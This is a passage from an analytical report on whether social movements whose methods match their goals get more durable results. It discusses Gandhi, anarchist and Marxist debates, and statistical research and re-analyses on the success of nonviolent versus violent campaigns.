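# Evidence from social movements on whether means consistent with ends produce durable outcomes

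## What does it mean for means to match ends?

Many political movements have held that their methods shape what they build. On this view, a movement that wants a free or democratic society has to act freely and democratically while pursuing it, because any domination it uses will persist in the result. Gandhi applied this argument to Indian self-rule, anarchists applied it to revolution, and democratic organisers have since applied it to protest camps, unions and cooperatives. In this report, means-ends consistency is the degree to which an actor's methods already follow the principles it says it wants to establish. Whether consistency leads to better or longer-lasting results is partly a factual question, and more than a century of campaigns, revolutions and democratic experiments provide evidence about it.

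The career of Julius Nyerere, who led Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) to independence from Britain in 1961, suggests that the answer is not simple. Nyerere urged his followers to renounce violence, arguing that it might destroy the colonial system but could not build a free society. Independence came without fighting. But *Strategic Nonviolence in Africa* (Presbey, 2006) recounts that a law passed a year later let the president detain anyone without charge, and that by the 1965 elections the country had a one-party constitution. This could mean that peaceful methods do not carry over into government, or that the methods were less principled than they looked, since Nyerere later described his nonviolence as practical and not philosophical. Presbey attributes the change to a mixture of causes, including self-serving expediency and the constraints of inheriting a state that already depended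 on force.

People now ask AI developers the same question. Some developers say they want AI to be safe or democratic, yet they speed up their work to stay ahead of rivals and decide alone on steps that put other people at risk. If methods do shape results, this conduct is a reason to doubt that they will achieve what they promise, even if they are sincere.

### The argument in its original texts

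Gandhi set out his version in 1909 in *Hind Swaraj* ("Indian Home Rule"), a dialogue between an impatient Reader and an Editor who speaks for Gandhi. In the text on the digital archive Literature of Colonial South Asia, the Reader wants to free India as Garibaldi freed Italy, starting with assassinations and moving on to guerrilla war. The Editor replies that Italy exchanged Austrian rulers for Italian ones and left its working people as unhappy as before. The Reader then asks why Indians should not use force for a good goal, since the English won wider voting rights that way. The Editor answers, "The means may be likened to a seed, the end to a tree," and says that Indians who copy English methods will get only what the English got.

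Gandhi supports this metaphor with an argument about fear. He argues that concessions a government makes under threat last only as long as the threat does. As an example, he says Britain issued a conciliatory proclamation at the end of the revolt of 1857 and weakened its effect once peace was secure. His argument implies a prediction about how long gains survive, which one can in principle check.

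He also gives the example of a watch. A man who fights for another man's watch ends up with stolen property, a man who pays for it has property of his own, and a man who pleads for it has a gift. The watch is the same in every case, but each method creates a different relation between the two men.

When the Reader asks for historical examples, the Editor replies that "soul-force", Gandhi's term for resisting through one's own suffering, "being natural, is not noted in history". This complaint about evidence has some merit, since chroniclers record battles more readily than reconciliations. But it also gives the theory's defenders a reason to dismiss any record that might count against it.

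Anarchists had reached a similar position earlier, through a dispute about organisation. In 1871 the General Council of the First International, a federation of workers' groups, resolved that workers must form their own political parties. Anarchists from the Swiss Jura answered with the Sonvilier Circular, which called the International the "embryo of the future human society" and asked how a free and equal society could come out of an authoritarian organisation. Gordon, in *Prefigurative Politics between Ethical Practice and Absent Promise*, reads this as an early argument from what social scientists now call path dependency, in which first steps in one direction make further steps that way more likely. The Jura anarchists expected the seizure of state power to fail because it would end in dictatorship, so their objection to it was not only moral.

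Half a century later the anarchist Emma Goldman, who had lived in Soviet Russia, added a psychological mechanism. In *My Further Disillusionment in Russia*, Goldman (1924) wrote that methods become, "through individual habit and social practice, part and parcel of the final purpose". She argued that a government that adopts coercion as a temporary necessity grows used to it and eventually honours the people who run the secret police. She blamed the method rather than the character of the Bolsheviks, because she thought any other party in control of the Russian state would have produced essentially the same result. She also rejected industrial backwardness as an explanation. But a single revolution cannot establish her claim, because the effects of Bolshevik methods are very hard to separate from those of war and hunger in one country's history.

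Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Bolshevik state that Goldman condemned, took up the question in his 1938 pamphlet *Their Morals and Ours*. According to *Our Morals and Theirs* (Price, 2020), his main aim was to counter the claim that his and Lenin's methods had led to Stalin's totalitarianism. Critics have often accused the pamphlet of teaching that the end justifies the means, but *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours*, in New Politics, finds the charge unconvincing. Trotsky wrote that only an end can justify a means, but that the end must also be justified, which it is if it leads to more human power over nature and to the abolition of the power of some people over others. A method is permissible, in his view, if it "really leads to the liberation of mankind".

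In a reply the same year, *On Their Morals and Ours*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1938) agreed that consequences alone can justify means. His objection concerns an ambiguity in the word "end", which can refer to the result an action actually has or to the result the actor has in mind. Dewey called the latter an "end-in-view". It guides action as an idea of a house guides a builder, but it cannot justify a method until somebody has examined what the method in fact brings about. In Dewey's view, Trotsky skipped this examination because he deduced the method from a supposed law of history, the class struggle. Dewey did not rule out class struggle, but he asked that it, and each way of conducting it, be judged by results.

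Of these writers, Dewey leaves the most room for evidence. Gandhi and Goldman believed they already knew which methods lead to freedom, and Trotsky believed he could derive them from a law of history. Dewey's principle is compatible with any finding about which methods work. If armed struggle or strict party discipline regularly produced free societies, he would have had to accept those methods.

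### Prefigurative politics

Prefigurative politics is the usual modern name for organising a movement now by the social relations it wants in the future, for example by deciding everything in open assemblies. The phrase grew out of the work of the political theorist Carl Boggs, who traced a "prefigurative tradition" to the nineteenth-century anarchists. *Marxism, Prefigurative Communism, and the Problem of Workers' Control* (Boggs, 1977) defined "prefigurative" as the embodiment, in a movement's ongoing practice, of the "forms of social relations, decision-making, culture, and human experience" that are its final goal. Boggs argued that Leninist and parliamentary socialist parties both reproduced the bureaucratic hierarchy they had set out to replace. He proposed instead local councils in factories and neighbourhoods, directly accountable to the people they served.

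Boggs wrote that governments or organised Marxist parties had destroyed some prefigurative movements, while others had failed because they relied on spontaneity or had been absorbed by trade unions, parties and states. So he did not present such movements as a proven way to win. Two years later, in a paper on the New Left protest movements of the 1960s, Wini Breines turned his adjective into the phrase "prefigurative politics". She tied it to participatory democracy and to "counter-institutions" that would build the new society inside the old one.

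Gordon thinks "prefiguration" is a poor term. It comes from Christian interpretation of the Bible, in which an earlier person or event prefigures a later one, as Adam prefigures Christ. The earlier one takes its meaning from a fulfilment that God has already guaranteed. Activists who say they prefigure the future therefore borrow, usually without noticing, a reassurance that the future will arrive. Goldman instead describes today as the parent of tomorrow, which implies that the present shapes the future but does not guarantee how it will turn out.

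His more useful complaint, for anyone who wants to test the idea, is that the word mixes two senses of "end", something valuable in itself and a later result. Members of an assembly who treat each other as equals this evening have achieved their end in the first sense, but that doesn't show whether their assembly brings an equal society any closer.

Another problem with Boggs's definition is that it puts no limit on what the goal may be. Gordon observes that it would cover the court-in-waiting of a pretender to a throne. It also covers white nationalists. *Prefigurative politics* (Fians, 2022) gives the example of activists who pursue a white supremacist society by setting up small "racially pure" communities. Because means-ends consistency describes a relation between methods and goals, a movement can be highly consistent and still pursue something terrible.

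### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that means must match ends may be making a moral, constitutive or causal claim, and the evidence bears on each very differently.

The moral claim is that inconsistent means are wrong whatever their results. Gandhi argued for it on the grounds that no one can be certain of being right, and a resister who accepts suffering instead of inflicting it harms only himself if he is mistaken. This argument does not depend on whether the resistance succeeds. No outcome can refute the moral claim, because on this view lying is wrong even when it helps a movement win.

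The constitutive claim is that some ends consist partly of the means used to reach them. If a committee of experts writes and imposes a constitution identical to the one an elected assembly would have adopted, the country has the same document, but its people have not given themselves a constitution. Similarly, in Gandhi's example, a watch is stolen property, a purchase or a gift depending on how someone gets it. The claim is about what "self-government" and "gift" mean, so no study of outcomes can confirm or refute it.

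If researchers count a result as democratic only when the movement reached it democratically, movements whose means match their ends will do better by definition. A fair test has to measure the result separately from the method, for example by checking whether the country holds free elections ten years later.

The causal claim is that consistent means make the desired result more likely or more durable. Only this claim can be tested with outcome data. Its defenders differ in how much they assert. Goldman wrote that no revolution can ever liberate unless its means are identical in spirit with its purposes, which one clear counterexample would refute. Gandhi was more careful, and said that love and pity are stronger than arms in "the majority of cases, if not, indeed, in all". Testing a claim about the majority of cases requires comparing many of them, which statistical research can do.

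The proposed mechanisms also lead to different predictions, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. If Gandhi is right about fear, concessions won by threat should lapse when the threat fades. If Goldman is right about habit, victorious movements should keep using the methods that brought them to power. If the Jura anarchists are right, a movement's early choice between central command and federation should still be visible in the institutions it leaves behind.

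### Why nonviolence is an imperfect stand-in

Most of the large studies compare nonviolent campaigns with violent ones and do not measure whether means are consistent with ends. They define a campaign as a series of connected mass actions with a stated political goal, usually with at least 1,000 participants. A nonviolent campaign relies mainly on unarmed methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, and a violent one relies mainly on organised armed force.

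Nonviolence is a reasonable proxy for matching means to ends when a movement wants liberal democracy. Liberal democracies are supposed to settle disputes by argument, votes and voluntary association, and a strike or boycott depends on persuading large numbers of people to take part. The proxy fails for other goals. If a movement wants a state run by command from the centre, seizing power through a disciplined armed party is consistent with that goal. The French socialist André Gorz made nearly this argument in 1968. According to Gordon, Gorz wrote that the revolutionary party "prefigures the proletarian State" and meant it as praise for the party's central organs.

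We can also infer little about how a movement governs itself from its nonviolence, since one leader can direct a peaceful campaign and an armed band can elect its officers. Goldman, who insisted firmly on the unity of means and ends, called revolution "indeed a violent process". She objected to violence as an established institution of government, and above all to centralised power. Participants in the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, which Fians treats as a landmark of prefigurative politics, disagreed about damaging the property of banks and corporations.

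For Gandhi, whether means match ends also depends on motive. In *Hind Swaraj* the Reader infers that passive resistance suits the weak, who may take up arms once they are strong, and the Editor calls this "gross ignorance". A leader who avoids violence because the other side has a better army therefore does not meet Gandhi's condition, although the campaign would count as nonviolent in any dataset. Presbey finds this tactical commitment to nonviolence in Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana as well as in Nyerere.

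No cross-national dataset in common use appears to code means-ends consistency directly. Building one would be laborious because coders would have to record what each movement said it wanted, record separately how it made decisions and treated opponents, and then judge the match without knowing the outcome. Until someone does this, a finding that nonviolent campaigns do better is evidence about nonviolence, and it supports the broader claim about consistency mainly where the goal was something like liberal democracy.

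### Winning, lasting, and lasting as promised

In this report, a movement succeeds, or wins, when it reaches its stated goal, such as removing a ruler, within the period that a study allows. Durability is how long the resulting regime, institution or policy survives. An outcome is faithful if it still matches what the movement said it wanted, so an outcome can last without being faithful.

Three invented cases show how these come apart:

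- A general strike forces a president to resign, and the country holds free elections. Two years later the army takes over. The movement won, but its result did not last.
- A guerrilla front promises land reform and competitive elections. It captures the capital and rules for fifty years without holding a vote. It won and its regime lasted, but not in the form it had promised.
- Residents of a province demand that the government hand the water supply to local assemblies, and the government refuses. In one valley they build their own system, which an open assembly still runs forty years later. The campaign lost, yet it left behind something durable and faithful on a small scale.

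Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure. Movements are coalitions, and their members often want different things from the same victory. Goals also shift. Gordon points out that anarchists in particular expect to revise their ends through experience, so it is difficult to say which ends a later observer should judge them by. A researcher can compare the outcome with the movement's public demands at the start or with its programme on the eve of victory, and the choice may change the conclusion.

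### Four statistical ideas

Researchers cannot randomly assign movements to violence or nonviolence, so they have to study movements that chose for themselves. Four ideas come up repeatedly in the research.

A **confounder** is a third factor that influences both the method and the result. For example, strong trade unions may make it easier both to organise a strike and to keep a democracy going afterwards. Peaceful methods and stable democracy would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Researchers try to deal with this by comparing cases that are alike in the suspected factor, but they can do so only for factors they have thought of and can measure.

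A **selection effect** occurs when a method falsely appears to cause an outcome because movements choose different methods in easier and harder circumstances. In a hypothetical set of 200 campaigns, 100 face weak governments and win 60% of the time, and 100 face strong governments and win 20% of the time, whatever method they use. If 80 of the campaigns against weak governments are nonviolent, but only 20 of those against strong governments are, then nonviolent campaigns win 52 times out of 100 and violent ones 28 times, entirely because they face different opponents.

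A **hazard** is the chance that something still standing, such as a democracy, breaks down in the next period. If 100 new democracies face a steady hazard of 10% a year, about 35 of them will still stand after ten years. With a hazard of 5%, about 60 will. Working with hazards lets researchers include democracies that are still standing when the data end, because each year of survival helps them estimate the hazard even if the final lifespan is unknown.

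An **instrumental variable** influences which method movements choose but affects their success in no other way. Suppose a foreign radio station broadcasts lessons in organising strikes, and by accident of geography its signal reaches only some regions. In those regions, the share of campaigns that are nonviolent rises from 40% to 60%, and the share that succeed rises from 30% to 36%. Dividing the 6-point rise in success by the 20-point rise in nonviolence gives 0.3, so switching to nonviolence would raise a campaign's chance of success by about 30 percentage points, at least among the campaigns that the broadcasts swayed. This estimate depends on the assumption that the signal affects success only through the choice of method. The assumption fails if mountains are what block the signal, because mountains also shelter guerrillas.

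## Do nonviolent campaigns win more often than violent ones?

Until the late 2000s, the claim that unarmed movements could do better than armed ones rested mostly on case studies, such as Solidarity in Poland and the revolt against Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, learned of these cases at a workshop in 2006 and suspected they were outliers, because unarmed protesters had lost in Hungary in 1956 and at Tiananmen Square in 1989. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the political scientist Maria Stephan, who also attended the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a convincing test, and the two spent the next few years building a dataset.

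### The dataset and its headline result

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Almost all aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede from a state. The data exclude movements for reform within a political system, such as the American civil rights movement.

To find nonviolent campaigns, the two researchers searched the literature on protest, checked the cases against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked specialists to correct the list. They took most of the violent campaigns from existing lists of civil wars and insurgencies. The main list includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as nonviolent if it was primarily or entirely unarmed, and as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. This rule forces mixed cases into one group or the other, including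 the African National Congress in South Africa, which used both kinds of method over its history.

A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. If it won significant concessions short of that goal, such as local autonomy instead of independence, it was a limited success. Campaigns still running in 2006 counted as failures, which may understate how often long insurgencies succeed.

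Early failures are missing from both groups. A protest movement that police crush in its first week leaves few records, and an armed group that an army destroys quickly never reaches 1,000 battle deaths. Stephan and Chenoweth call the missing protest movements the major limitation of their study, because their absence could inflate the success rate of nonviolent campaigns.

By these rules, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) finds no clear basis in the cross-national data for such a large advantage.

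The two researchers expanded the work into a book of the same title in 2011. In its first chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, they shortened the time limit for success to one year from a campaign's peak and compared results by goal. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often than violent ones at changing a regime and slightly more often at ending an occupation. But no nonviolent secession campaign succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. Across all goals, about one in four nonviolent campaigns failed completely.

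These figures measure whether campaigns won, not whether the results lasted, and they provide little evidence about principled nonviolence. Stephan and Chenoweth write that the vast majority of participants in nonviolent struggles have not been committed to nonviolence on religious or ethical grounds, so most of the victories in the data were won by people who would fail Gandhi's test of motive.

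### How unarmed campaigns are supposed to win

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation starts with how hard it is to join a campaign. A guerrilla has to leave home, train, risk death and be willing to kill. Someone who stays away from work for a day or stops buying from a company owned by the president's friends needs much less courage and can go back to ordinary life afterwards. They describe moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers to joining, and argue that all of them are lower for unarmed resistance.

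Lower barriers should produce larger and more varied movements. In East Timor, which Indonesia occupied from 1975, the armed resistance never fielded more than 1,500 active fighters, while the later nonviolent campaign drew in tens of thousands of people, including Indonesian students. A large movement can replace arrested members, and a varied one has more ways to apply pressure, because dock workers, shopkeepers and civil servants can each withhold something different. Convergence, an American magazine for organisers, points out that the link between nonviolence and success in the data depends on the size of the movement. If so, unarmed methods help mainly because they attract people. An armed movement that attracted as many might do as well, and the book lists mass popular support among the reasons some insurgencies win.

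Size and variety should in turn lead to defections, in which soldiers, police, officials or business owners stop cooperating with the government. A soldier is more likely to have a cousin in a large crowd than in a small guerrilla band, and he can join the crowd without fearing that its members will kill him. The 2008 statistics support only part of this argument. Among nonviolent campaigns, large-scale defections by security forces raised the odds of success over failure about 46-fold, though the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns and is probably very imprecise. But the two researchers found no significant effect of nonviolent methods on the likelihood of such defections. They suggest that their measure was too narrow because it left out civil servants and business elites. Their data also do not show whether the defections came before the government began to fall, and some soldiers may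 defect because they can see that it is already falling.

The last step is backfire, in which repression turns people against the government that uses it. Officials can present an attack on armed rebels as self-defence more easily than an attack on a funeral procession. When governments responded with violence, the odds of full success over failure were about six times higher for nonviolent campaigns than for violent ones, so unarmed movements seem to withstand repression better than armed ones. But nonviolent campaigns that met violent repression did no better on average than those that did not.

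### The Philippines in 1986

The fall of Ferdinand Marcos, one of Stephan and Chenoweth's main cases, includes most of these steps. Marcos declared martial law in 1972 and ruled with American backing. A communist guerrilla force, the New People's Army, spread across the country in the late 1970s without coming close to power. Some frustrated members of the moderate opposition tried arson and bombing after a disappointing election in 1978. They won no concessions, and the American government blacklisted them as terrorists.

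In 1983 a military escort killed the opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila airport as he returned from exile. About 2 million people from all social classes turned out for his funeral procession. The leaders of the Catholic Church, who had cooperated with Marcos under martial law, began to denounce his abuses, and business people in Manila's financial district organised weekly protests. The killing backfired as the theory describes, bringing in groups that the guerrillas had never reached.

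Marcos called an early presidential election for February 1986, expecting to win or rig it. Aquino's widow, Corazon, ran against him and told her supporters that she would not tolerate violence. A citizens' group trained half a million volunteers to watch the polls. When Marcos claimed victory despite the monitors' counts, she led a rally of 2 million people. Her supporters then held a general strike, started a run on banks controlled by his associates, and boycotted those associates' businesses and the state media.

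Meanwhile, disaffected officers around Juan Ponce Enrile had been planning an armed attack on the presidential palace. The regime discovered the plot, and the officers barricaded themselves in two camps outside Manila, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. Archbishop Jaime Sin called on the public to protect them. Hundreds of thousands of unarmed people, among them nuns and priests, stood between the rebels and Marcos's tanks. The tanks withdrew, and soldiers across the country mutinied. The Reagan administration made clear that it would stop aid, and on 25 February American helicopters flew Marcos and his family out of the palace.

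The case fits the theory in one respect, because the crowds made it harder for soldiers to obey orders and safer for them to defect. But a conspiracy of armed officers started the mutiny that the crowds protected, and Marcos depended on the United States, which decided to stop supporting him. It is hard to say whether the protesters would have won without the mutiny or the loss of American support.

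Burma's 1988 uprising shows that high participation is not enough for a campaign to succeed. Hundreds of thousands of students, monks, workers and civil servants joined a nationwide strike that August. Army units fired on them with automatic weapons and killed more than 1,000 people in three days. The military allowed an election in 1990, lost it heavily and ignored the result.

### The 3.5% rule

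In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no government in the historical data had survived a challenge in which at least 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. Activists have quoted the figure ever since. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the 3.5% figure as a summary of past movements and warns against using it as a target. A movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 drew more than 6% of the population at its peak and still failed, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception. The threshold is not necessary for success either, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. People also join more readily when a government looks close to collapse, so a huge crowd may be partly a sign of coming victory rather than its cause.

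### Success rates since 2010

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extends the count to 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that sought to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Among the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded outright. The long-run averages had hardly changed, but recent success rates were much lower. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time from 2010 onward, when violent campaigns succeeded 8% of the time.

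Chenoweth notes that nonviolence still outperformed violence by four to one in the last decade, compared with two to one over the whole period. The ratio doubled because both methods became less successful. The gap between their success rates barely changed: it was about 25 percentage points over the whole period and about 26 since 2010.

The decline came as unarmed revolt became more common than ever. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns of this kind between 2010 and 2019, up from the previous record of 60 in the decade before.

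Harvard Magazine was still giving the same rates in July 2025. The Nonviolent Action Lab, the research group that Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, gives a much bleaker figure on its web page, where it states that about 90% of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. The page gives no method or list of cases, so this figure cannot be compared with the 34% figure. It may cover a narrower group of movements or use a stricter definition of victory.

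### When mass movements led to democracy

Success rates by decade do not show how much of a change is due to chance or to differences between the countries where people protest. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a formal model covering 1900 to 2019. Unlike Chenoweth's work, it measures whether a country became a democracy, whatever else the campaign wanted or won.

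They used an electoral democracy index based on expert ratings, which runs from 0 to 1. A country counted as having made a transition if its score rose from below 0.4 one year to above 0.4 the next. For protest, they used a newer dataset, Opposition Movements and Groups, and kept only campaigns that explicitly demanded democracy or liberal reforms. They included campaigns that involved violence in the main analysis, then analysed nonviolent and violent campaigns separately. They counted a country as mobilised while a campaign was active and for two years afterwards, since elections often take that long to organise.

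In simplified form, the model is:

Pr(democracy this year, given none last year) = f(θ × mobilisation + β × other factors)

Mobilisation equals 1 if the country is mobilised and 0 if not. The other factors are income per person, population and the number of years the country has been under autocratic rule. The function f turns the sum into a probability. The number θ (theta) measures how strongly mobilisation is associated with a transition, and most earlier studies assumed it was the same in 1920 as in 1990.

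To test whether the factors' effects stayed constant over time, Dahl and colleagues first fitted the model to a growing stretch of years and checked whether the fit drifted more than chance would allow. It did for much of the period from the 1940s on, most sharply around 1989. They then let the effect of one factor at a time vary over the years. Doing this for mobilisation improved the model far more than doing it for income, population or any other factor.

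The resulting curve for θ is close to zero for most of the twentieth century. It becomes clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaks just before 2000 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by about 2014. It also rises briefly in the early 1900s, but so few countries had mass campaigns then that Dahl and colleagues advise against interpreting this rise. The curve for nonviolent campaigns alone is similar. Dahl and colleagues found no evidence that violent campaigns were associated with democratic transitions in any period, either in their own data or in Chenoweth and Stephan's.

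Campaigns and transitions are both rare, so a few famous cases could produce such a curve. To check, the researchers randomly picked successful campaigns from the peak period and recoded them as failures, in batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20. More than 20 would have had to fail before the peak noticeably flattened. They then did the reverse for the years after 2010, and recoding about 10 failures as democratic transitions was enough to weaken the decline substantially. The peak is therefore very secure and the decline somewhat less so, although ten more democracies in a decade would be a large change.

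They also ran the same kind of model for two other outcomes, the fall of a leader and attempted coups.

| Period | Leader loses power | Coup attempt | Transition to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early 1980s | More likely after mobilisation for most of the period | More likely, at least after 1945 | No detectable effect |
| Early 1980s to about 2010 | More likely, but weakening | More likely until the mid-1990s | More likely |
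| Since the mid-2010s | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Before the 1980s, mass movements often helped bring down rulers without bringing democracy, as in Iran in 1979. Such movements no longer have a detectable effect on whether leaders fall, and in that respect today's autocrats look safer than those of the Cold War.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the idea that means determine ends, under which peaceful mobilisation should have led to democracy in 1955 as well as in 1995. A weaker version fits better, in which peaceful mass action helps produce democracy when other conditions are favourable, and armed campaigns do not help even then.

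The study does not establish that mobilisation caused the transitions, because weak regimes may both attract protest and be more likely to democratise. Dahl and colleagues reply that they see no clear reason why this bias would change over time. But it may have changed if mobile phones and social media have made campaigns easier to start, because more people may now be confronting governments they have little chance of beating. In that case, the success rate would fall even if protest were as powerful as before. Chenoweth considered a similar possibility and came to doubt it, because armed campaigns have also become less successful even as they have become rarer. That reply is not decisive, since armed groups lost much of their outside funding when the Cold War ended. The 2008 study had found that foreign state support nearly tripled their odds of success.

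### Explanations for the decline

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the recent decline in nonviolent campaigns' success mostly to changes in the movements themselves, including their smaller size. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population in the 1980s, 2.7% in the 1990s and only 1.3% since 2010. Dahl and colleagues disagree that size explains the decline. In their data, average campaign size fell between the late 1980s and 2010, when mobilisation was most effective, and rose afterwards, when it was less effective. The two findings may conflict partly because Chenoweth measures size as a share of the population, while Dahl and colleagues use brackets of headcounts. As populations grow, a crowd of the same size becomes a smaller share. Still, campaigns were also large before the 1980s, when few led to democracy.

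Chenoweth also argues that recent movements rely too much on street demonstrations, which people can now organise online at short notice, and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation that put more pressure on a government. Quick online organising may also leave a movement without leaders who can plan or negotiate. The data that Dahl and colleagues examined give little support to this point about leadership, since the share of campaigns with coordinated leadership fell during the most effective period and rose after 2010. They found that social diversity did not track success any better, since campaigns in the most effective years involved fewer social groups on average.

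They add that social media cannot explain why protest rarely led to democracy before 1980. But protest may have been ineffective in 1955 and 2015 for different reasons, so an explanation of the recent decline does not also have to cover the Cold War period.

More than half of nonviolent movements in the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. This increase coincided with the decline in success rates, but researchers disagree about whether violent fringes cause movements to fail, and governments sometimes send in agents to provoke the violence.

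Other writers put more weight on governments. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work*, Race Maksimovic (2026) argues that regimes have adapted their repression and that the theory of nonviolent struggle is out of date. Chenoweth granted in 2020 that states may have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but found changes in the movements a more compelling explanation. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth now considers the decline in defections, especially in the security forces, even more significant than the reliance on street protest. Autocrats purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, train troops not to sympathise with crowds, and bring in foreign forces with no family ties to the protesters, as Bahrain did with Saudi forces.

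Repression has not increased in a way that matches the decline. On a scale from 0 to 1, average physical repression in autocracies with mass campaigns fell from 0.63 in the 1980s to 0.45 in the 2010s. Dahl and colleagues say the same of legal controls on civil society groups, but their figures are less clear. Those controls averaged 0.62 in the 1980s, 0.48 in the 1990s and 0.51 in the 2010s, so they were slightly tighter in the 2010s than in the 1990s, when protest was most effective. Both measures are national averages and could miss targeted surveillance or the treatment of a particular movement.

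Governments can also make concessions and later withdraw them. In Sudan, an uprising that began in 2018 ended Omar al-Bashir's rule and led to promises of a transition to democracy, but in 2021 the army dissolved the transitional council. Gandhi predicted that concessions made out of fear would lapse once the threat faded. He had armed threats in mind, but strikes and mass protests also force governments to act against their will, and the gains they win seem just as open to reversal.

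Dahl and colleagues favour an explanation based on international politics and the choices of elites. During the Cold War, the United States often supported dictators because it feared what free elections might bring. From the 1980s, that fear declined, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev loosened party control, and lenders sometimes tied loans to political reform, as in Kenya. Officials who abandoned a ruler in those years could expect a future as democratic politicians. After 2001, Western governments prioritised counterterrorism, and China offered autocrats money and diplomatic support with no democratic conditions. When the Egyptian army overthrew an elected president in 2013, the United States did not impose sanctions or call it a coup.

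Only this account fits both the rise and the fall. But its authors chose the examples after seeing the curve, and they describe them as suggestive. Chenoweth doubts that foreign patrons have much control over how their allies treat protesters, and in the 2008 study international sanctions made no difference to the success of nonviolent campaigns. That test would have missed the American pressure on Marcos, however, because no state formally sanctioned the Philippines.

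## Does the advantage of nonviolent campaigns survive re-analysis?

The finding that nonviolent campaigns won about twice as often as violent ones comes mainly from Stephan and Chenoweth's dataset. Critics have since searched it for missing cases, reclassified its campaigns and rerun the statistical analysis. Some dispute the success rates themselves, while others accept the rates but question whether nonviolence caused them.

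### Failures that nobody recorded

The two researchers acknowledged that their data miss some protest movements that failed early. Successful movements are usually recorded whatever their methods, and failed armed revolts are harder to overlook than failed nonviolent campaigns because violence attracts attention from abroad. The missing campaigns are therefore likely to be mostly nonviolent failures, which would make the 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns too high.

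The selection of cases adds to the problem. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, notes that the nonviolent campaigns came mainly from three works that never aimed to be complete, while the violent campaigns came from more systematic lists of wars. One of the three works studied transitions from autocracy to democracy, so it concentrated on successful movements. Another covered "major examples" of civil resistance and relied on English-language material in British libraries.

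Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how many failures would have to be missing. The original rate corresponds to about 56 successes among 106 nonviolent campaigns. If k failed campaigns are missing, the true success rate is:

56 / (106 + k)

The success rate for nonviolent campaigns would fall to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns, if researchers had missed about 110 nonviolent failures, which is more than the total number of nonviolent campaigns they found. If they had missed about 55, the nonviolent rate would be 35%. In a standard test against the roughly 217 violent campaigns, the difference would then be statistically insignificant, which means that chance could plausibly have produced a gap of that size.

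The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for missing cases in Latin America and, according to Dworschak, found 13 campaigns that seemed to meet the dataset's criteria but were not in it. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth agreed in 2016 that the dataset had left out some cases, but said Lehoucq might have applied different criteria. The three successes show that missing campaigns are not all failures. If researchers had overlooked 110 nonviolent campaigns that succeeded as often as Lehoucq's, the overall success rate for nonviolent campaigns would be about 40%, still well above the 26% for violent ones.

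Chenoweth and Stephan ran their own robustness test in the 2011 book. They treated half of the violent campaigns as if they were failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still did not have a higher success rate. The number treated this way, about 108, is close to the number that would make the two rates equal. Dworschak calls this a useful first step but objects that it compares only raw success rates and ignores other differences between the campaigns.

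Later versions of the dataset may be more complete. Version 1.3, which covers 1900 to 2019, is the first in its series whose documentation mentions news articles as a source. Chenoweth's success rates for the years in the original dataset were almost identical to the original rates. But version 1.3's compilers still relied heavily on case studies and expert advice, so it may share some of the original dataset's bias.

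### Rerunning the original models

The book's main statistical evidence is eight regression models that estimate how strongly nonviolence predicts success among campaigns that are similar in other respects. The fullest model controls for the country's population, power and level of democracy, the number of participants, violent repression, the campaign's goal, the continent and the decade. Only 134 of the 323 campaigns had data on all of these factors. Of these, 29 of the 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 23 of the 84 violent ones.

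Dworschak reran all eight models with the book's own data and code and got almost exactly the same estimates. But in the printed table, three of the estimates for nonviolence have three asterisks, the mark for significance at the 1% level, although they were not significant even at the 10% level. According to a footnote in the book, nonviolence and the number of participants were "jointly significant". A joint test checks whether at least one of two factors matters, so that result could be due to the number of participants alone.

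In the fullest model, the estimate for nonviolence is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.68. This means nonviolent campaigns had about 1.5 times the odds of success of comparable violent ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 times to nearly 6 times, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm. Without the controls for continent and decade, the odds ratio is about 2.6, significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

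To test how missing failures would affect this second model, Dworschak used 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that the regressions had dropped because of missing data. He filled the gaps with statistically plausible values and added one to five of these campaigns, chosen at random, to the sample, repeating this 10,000 times for each number. Adding a single failure was usually enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the 10% level.

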